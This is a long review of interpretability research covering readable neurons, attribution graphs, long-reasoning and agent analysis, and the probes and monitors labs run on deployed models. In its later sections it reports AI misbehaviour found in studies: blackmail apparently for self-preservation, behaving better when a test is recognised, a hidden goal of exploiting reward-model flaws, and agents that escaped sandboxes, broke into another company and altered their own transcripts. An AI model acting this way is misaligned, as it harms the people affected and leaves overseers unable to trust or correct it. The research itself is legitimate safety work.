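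Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When he retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller models had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller model might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger model had several for different kinds of car.

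Cammarata tested the superposition hypothesis more directly by cutting a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, this layer should have become unreadable. Instead, its neurons became more general. One covered curves at many angles, for which the original network had separate neurons. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to arbitrary mixtures, though a layer that detects curves and circles has closely related features to merge. A language model short of neurons for facts about chemistry and medieval history might not.

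Two earlier studies are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron. It also split some neurons with several meanings into cleaner features. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study found newer image models no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Cammarata's better tools may explain the difference. Repeating Zimmermann and colleagues' test on his retrained networks, with participants who don't know which model they are judging, would show whether those networks are clearer.

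### How a neuron gets several meanings

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops others during training, each building on earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the fully trained neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

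The two accounts make different predictions about training. If a model packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, a new meaning could appear in any neuron with room for it. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be related to one the neuron already has. Researchers can check this by following neurons through copies of a model saved during training, as Cammarata did with some neurons.

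A chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two ideas, so Cammarata's account would be more convincing if people who didn't know the outcome could predict a neuron's next meaning, or tell its real history from a made-up one. Knowing the history of a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" makes it easier to understand, but an inspector still couldn't tell from its activation alone which of the two was in the text.

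### Audits of large language models

Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on choices about what to count. One is how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, so including weak activations gives it more jobs. Another is whether responses to closely related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, are one job or two. The software can also make mistakes. It found unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* because it looked only at earlier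 words, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata considers the score only a rough guide.

The audit also needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives, such as the possibility here that a capable language model can find a common theme in almost any set of excerpts. If the same audit found one main job for, say, 60% of random directions in the model's activations, the 90% figure would be much less impressive. The 1.7% from 2023 is not a fair baseline because it came from an older model, weaker tools and a different measure.

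*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim more specifically. The study comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata, who works there, is a coauthor. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations.

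Tigges and colleagues also looked at which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, although some really did have several meanings. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
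- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- **Writing new text.** A model used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive because the descriptions had to work on text that nobody had used to write them. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, since a neuron may also respond to something its description omits. The 95% is weaker than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, then in 10,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of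 its flags would be right. Passages on closely related subjects would be harder to judge than random text.

### The number of neurons per token

A large share of neurons can be dispensable while the number that matters is still too large to read. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for models without experts:

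| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in every family. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. This is the most direct evidence on whether reading neurons scales, and it is unfavourable. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token. That is less than a thousandth of the number of neurons needed in the largest Gemma 3 model, but the CLT keeps its number low by leaving a substantial error.

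Goodfire's 92.2% figure also excludes the "shared expert" in each layer, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared experts' neurons, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12% at the same loss.

The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent clarity. An expert sees only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

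A particular behaviour does not necessarily need hundreds of thousands of neurons. The 2.9% limit applies to predictions of all kinds of text, while the grammar task needed about 200 neurons to preserve a single choice between two verbs. A short list of neurons may therefore be enough to answer a narrow question, but a complete account of how a large model predicts even one token would be enormous.

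### Neurons and transcoders

The best evidence against reading neurons directly came from a 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoders outperformed neurons on every metric. Their baseline kept only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, which is a crude way to explain a particular output. A neuron that fires strongly at every full stop would pass the threshold, while a weakly active one that determines which of two names the model outputs might not. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never reported the obvious alternative, tracing neurons with the same gradient-based method they used for the CLT.

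The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that neurons would have performed better. Arora and colleagues numerically compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not CLTs, and those autoencoders had only about 33,000 features per layer, so larger ones might have done better. Goodfire's results also make thresholds look more sensible, because they show that a model depends most on its strongest activations. To settle the question, researchers would have to trace the same prompts in the same model with both methods, limit both graphs to the same number of nodes, and test which one better predicts the effects of interventions on the original model.

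Even if CLTs gave clearer graphs, neurons would still have practical advantages, because researchers can use them to examine a new model immediately, or to compare many saved copies from one training run, without training a dictionary for each.

### Where superposition might still occur

A neuron can have several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes: the model's features might be perpendicular but not line up with neurons, the model might represent features non-linearly, or it might not use separate features at all. Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model.

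Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, with errors that would probably not be worth correcting. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into simpler parts and found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

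This would help more with labelling neurons than with tracing circuits. Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, where interference can still produce misleading connections between even perfectly readable neurons, much as it does between CLT features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, who took part in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons write to the residual stream. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An existing automated description, based only on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention the name.

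In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to contribute several unrelated concepts on different inputs. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

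### Describing neurons and explaining behaviour

Some uses of neurons require only a few good descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, without labelled examples, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in open models. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.

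Explaining a whole behaviour takes more than labelling individual neurons. The 257 neurons in the Dallas example allow up to about 33,000 direct connections, and the labels don't show which connections matter or why attention moved information from one word to another. This gap helps explain why experts react so differently to the same results. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since Hilton's is about whole models and Cammarata's is about labels for single neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant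 change to the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledges that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Descriptions may also fail on unusual inputs. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The malware request with scrambled spelling, which Ameisen and colleagues could not explain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would be a useful test. A graph made of neurons would have no error nodes on the scrambled words, so researchers could at least see which neurons led to the refusal and check whether those neurons' descriptions still made sense.

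## Experiments on long reasoning and tool-using agents

An attribution graph explains one output token, but many models now write thousands of tokens before they finish a task. Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Agents also use tools, such as a web browser, and read the results before deciding what to do next.

Suppose an agent generates 20,000 tokens while repairing a program. Explaining every token would take 20,000 graphs. One of the acronym graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made had 55 nodes after default pruning, and 20,000 graphs of that size would have 1.1 million nodes in total. Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two to compute each graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, so computing 20,000 would take two to four weeks. Lindsey and colleagues reported that a trained person needs one to two hours to read a graph, so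 reading them all would take 10 to 20 years of full-time work.

These estimates are optimistic because they come from short prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cross-layer transcoder averages 235 active features per token. At that rate, a graph for the last token in a sequence of about 20,000 would have to account for about 4.7 million active features. Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, partly because larger graphs fitted poorly in memory. The same limit would keep fewer than two in every thousand of these features.

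Software can do some of the work of reading attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group and label features. It covers only one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores how the features influence one another. Even with perfect labels, the graphs would remain separate. A graph for token 15,000 might lead back to a number at token 9,000, but that number is part of the graph's input, so the graph doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

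### Choosing which tokens to trace

Researchers could trace only a few tokens, but the results would then depend on which ones they chose. A graph for the final answer may show only that the model copied it from the line above. Tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain seem more promising, but the uncertainty may only have been between "so" and "therefore". A bad plan may also start with a token that the model was almost certain to write. Any rule for choosing tokens therefore assumes something about where the important decisions happen, which is part of what the graphs were meant to show.

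### Why attribution stops at a written token

Even with the right tokens, one graph would not connect to the next, because the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities and feeds it back as text. Attribution relies on gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change, and gradients do not pass through the random choice.

Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 40% and "So" a probability of 60%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Wait" if the number is below 0.40. If the number is 0.25, raising the probability of "Wait" to 41% changes nothing. If it is 0.405, the same increase changes the token from "So" to "Wait", and the rest of the answer may go in a different direction. The gradient doesn't capture this effect because it is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it is undefined.

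Researchers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the text fixed and measuring how earlier tokens affect the probability of later ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with graphs whose nodes are pieces of text rather than features. They add up influence along paths, which lets them measure how a word in the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning in between. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores how much each token supports or opposes a whole response, using extra memory that grows only linearly with length. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) leaves steps out to estimate how each step's probability depends on earlier ones. All three methods identify influential text, but not the parts of the model that used it.

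In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace influence backward through conversations in which agents use tools. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution points to the message just before it, which confirms a cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Tang and colleagues repeat the attribution for each earlier message they reach, until they get to the customer's original message. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample.

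The method is practical because it can use an open model to trace a conversation written by a closed one. For the same reason, it finds where information came from but not the mechanism by which the closed model used it. Researchers could chain attribution graphs in the same way, starting a new graph at each earlier token that matters. If every graph led to three new tokens, going back seven steps would take 3,280 graphs.

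### Measuring the influence of sentences

To find out how much it mattered that a model wrote one sentence and not another, researchers can let it write something else. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence $S_i$, the researchers followed these steps:

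1. Delete $S_i$ and everything after it, then have the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations whose first sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from $S_i$.
3. Have the model continue another 100 times with $S_i$ in place.
4. Compare the final answers, $A$, from the two sets.

The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\right]$$

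Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. Sentence 13 then proposed converting the number to decimal first, which sharply raised the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation. A graph for the token "19" might also miss it.

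Resampling takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence, each about half the length of the solution on average, requires about 30 million tokens, or 7,000 times the original text. The total grows with the square of the length, so the 20,000-token run would need nearly 700 million tokens. An agent's tools would also have to run again for each continuation, and a live website might have changed. Even 100 samples give only a rough estimate, because the standard error is 5 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%.

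Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver" attention heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the ones that make plans or express doubt. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. However, the attention a sentence received from them had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiment. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and used the effects to draw what they call a tentative circuit. The parts of this circuit are sentences, so it describes how sentences in the written reasoning depend on one another, not how the network computes each step.

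A model can also restate a deleted sentence in different words, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They studied a scenario in which four reasoning models blackmailed someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. This is evidence against assuming that the stated motive explains the decision, but a motive can affect a decision without appearing in the text.

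Macar and colleagues also show that artificial edits can be misleading. The handwritten sentences they inserted to discourage blackmail had an average effect close to zero, but when they had the model generate sentences with similar meanings, some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely.

Another experiment moved reasoning between prompts, much as patching moves activations between runs. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer and chose cases where its reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then copied that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. In such cases, tracing only the few most important sentences would miss most of the hint's influence.

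### Attribution graphs as signals for a classifier

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method that first appeared in 2025 and checks reasoning steps without anyone having to read the graphs. CRV replaces the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and makes one attribution graph for each reasoning step. It then reduces each graph to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features, their average strength and how densely they connect. A classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the step is wrong.

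The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each score below is the percentage chance that a method ranks a wrong step as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Tested on | Best other method | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on one of the other tasks | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
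| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8 and 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1 and 69.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 and 57.0 | 70.6 |

CRV beat every alternative on tasks included in its training, so the graphs contain information about errors. It transferred poorly to other tasks, which suggests that it learned task-specific signs of error rather than a general sign of bad reasoning. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also have to wrongly flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps. Zhao and colleagues consider it too computationally intensive to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

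Feature strength and influence contributed more to the classifier's success than the shape of the graph did. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of feature strength and influence lowered the score from 92.5 to 88.3, while removing those of shape lowered it to 90.9. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon, 2026) likewise found that particular edges were more informative than overall shape in graphs made by patching. It recommends comparing such classifiers with ones that use the raw patching data or only the prompt, since those can also do well without a graph.

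In one case, Zhao and colleagues used CRV to investigate an error as well as detect it. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers used the graph to trace it to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. The feature clearly affected the error, but a last-layer feature can do little except push the output towards particular tokens, so the experiment doesn't explain what led the model to multiply too soon.

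CRV also has trouble with longer reasoning. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), it ran out of memory on two of four datasets when run on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Shen and colleagues built a detector that traces fewer tokens. It discards the tokens the model was most certain about, then replaces each remaining candidate to see how much the sentence and its continuation change. This cut the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and peak memory by about half.

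The detector turns the resulting graphs into vectors and compares them with vectors for the written reasoning. It treats a large mismatch as a sign that the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Accuracy was between 69% and 78%. On logic questions, it fell from 69% to 58% when the researchers selected tokens by uncertainty alone, and to 61% when they used only the replacement test.

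The labels limit what this result can show. People labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful from visible signs in the text, without knowing what the model had computed, so a detector can reproduce the labels without finding a real mismatch between the text and the computation. Like CRV, the detector uses circuits as signals and does not explain what went wrong.

### A circuit that explains hesitation

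*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of a behaviour in long reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues studied why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, so often writes "Wait". They trained transcoders to reproduce only the difference between the reasoning model's MLP layers and those of the model it was built from. This typically took 0.1 to 10 active features per token, far fewer than reproducing the layers in full.

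In one maths problem, the model correctly concluded after about 1,100 tokens that the answer was 70, yet its most likely next token was "Wait". The graph for this token contained features that promote words of hesitation and features active on the prompt's formatting, but no meaningful contribution from "70" and no features for checking the answer. The added features thus seemed to trigger hesitation without checking the answer, although the older parts of the model, which Hu and colleagues did not break into features, might still have been checking it.

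The researchers then tested the account on whole responses. They identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Some of the drop in "wait" was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen many of the features for promoting such words. A more convincing test was to add the features back to the reasoning model with the original MLP layers. The formatting features alone gave a rate of 0.2 and the hesitation features alone 1.5, but together they restored the full 5.5. Suppressing the features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

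Hu and colleagues could extend their analysis from one graph to thousands of tokens because hesitation occurs repeatedly, apparently through the same features. Researchers have no such repetition to use when an agent makes a decision only once in a run.

### Web agents that invent page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to explain why agents often choose actions that aren't available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct visited live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, it chose one that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed.

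A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could predict the error from the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. It ranked an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along a direction found by a probe, just as the agent began to name the page element, corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

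Finding the components responsible for invented actions was much harder. Disturbing single attention heads or MLP layers could make the agent fail, but it then tended to write garbled text rather than plausible inventions such as "Search". The best combination of changes, strengthening all the heads in layer 22 and weakening three MLP layers, corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering with the probe would correct about 574 errors and cause 98, while changing the components would correct 60 and cause 34.

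The probe's direction is useful but does not explain the model's behavior. It lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the text format of the action list, so it partly reflected the format. Features from an existing sparse autoencoder did not explain the behavior either, because those that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the invented word "Search", but not which property of the list was responsible. The source of a choice also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value, so it could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that even the narrower decision of whether to call a tool depends on the wording of the request, the task, the tool definitions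 and the prompt's template.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to create the closely matched pairs of runs that patching needs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in just 28% of pairs, and the two runs were often on quite different pages.

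## What laboratories use on their deployed models

The web agents' invented actions were easier to correct with a probe than to explain. Laboratories make a similar tradeoff with their commercial models. Most of the methods they describe using on model internals read or change the information in an activation without tracing the circuit that produced it.

### Probes on live traffic

A linear probe needs very little compute because it uses activations that the model produces anyway. The probe's score for an activation vector $x$ is $w^{\top}x + b$, where the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are learned in training. If the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, the probe needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions.

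Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built monitors in which probes check traffic first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, compares the two. Anthropic's probes read every layer and check a request together with the model's answer for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's monitor reads one middle layer and checks only the input for cyberattacks. Existing jailbreaks still got past every method in the Google DeepMind study more than 1% of the time.

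Suppose the probe sends 2% of the traffic to a reviewing model that needs as much compute as the model it checks. Reviewing then adds about 2% to the compute, whereas reviewing all the traffic would double it. But the reviewing model never receives the cases the probe misses.

Those two monitors are meant to detect people misusing a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for detecting misbehaviour by the company's own models. Its first layer also consists of activation probes, and the later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and finally people.

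Investigators don't always have activations to read. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Henry concludes that no one read the model's internals, which doesn't mean they were unreadable. The incident is therefore no evidence that internal methods would have failed, though it involved the long agent runs that circuit tracing handles worst.

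### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical success of internal methods came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main example of useful work. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might behave worse outside them.

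The auditors responded by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting one while it runs. To get a vector for "this is a test", researchers can compare activations on two sets of prompts:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{test}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of prompts used with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test prompt states that the model is being tested, and the control prompt matches it except for that statement. The researchers then replace each activation $x$ with $x - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction, and run the alignment tests again.

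Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time when auditors suppressed its representation of being tested. They didn't need to know which attention heads recognise a test or how that recognition changes the answer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple vector.

The 8% comes from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Steering also only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, so it may still have recognised some of them. A vector made by subtraction can also include concepts other than the one it is named for. If prompts about testing also make a model more cautious, subtracting $v$ removes some of that caution, which may itself cause the model to misbehave. Subtracting random vectors of the same length is a useful check for general damage, but it can't separate the effects of two concepts that share a direction.

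### Turning activations into text

Steering requires researchers to know what they are looking for, but in an audit they often begin with a strange transcript and no good hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder is meant to remove that step by describing an activation in ordinary sentences.

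It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim V(x)$$

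where $z$ is the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.
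2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the vector more accurately. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. This raises the variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so two copies of a capable model could develop a private code. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To check the finished versions for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

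The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. All of these checks compare the descriptions with the prompt, which researchers can read. An auditor wants to know about the model's unstated reasoning, which researchers can't look up in the same way. The verbalizer might also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

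The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. One test used the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, with which Lindsey and colleagues had shown planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Opus 4.6, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This suggests that the descriptions are loosely connected to what the model does next.

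### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. This is the strongest of the cases because the final evidence was in the training data and did not depend on the descriptions being accurate.

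Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to measure how often the model represented a situation as a test when its responses didn't mention one. They checked the descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response and counted the response if any referred to an evaluation. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested.

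Steering the model towards or away from "this is a test" moved the measure in the expected direction. Making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. However, the measure can't be used to estimate how often the model recognises a test, because reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise it. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually didn't include the relevant passage.

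A third experiment gave an auditing agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score its answers. The agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned that these flaws were documented. Agents with natural language autoencoders could do this without access to any of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

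The success depended on choosing the right layer, though. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the scoring flaws behind them. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, ordinary searches found the answer quickly and the descriptions added nothing.

Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 20,000-token agent run would produce 10 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything above about 10,000 tokens impractical, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long run to read. Training also takes a lot of compute. The second stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

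### An attribution graph in the same audit

Circuit analysis played a part in the Opus 4.6 audit. The auditors had noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one transcript, a user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

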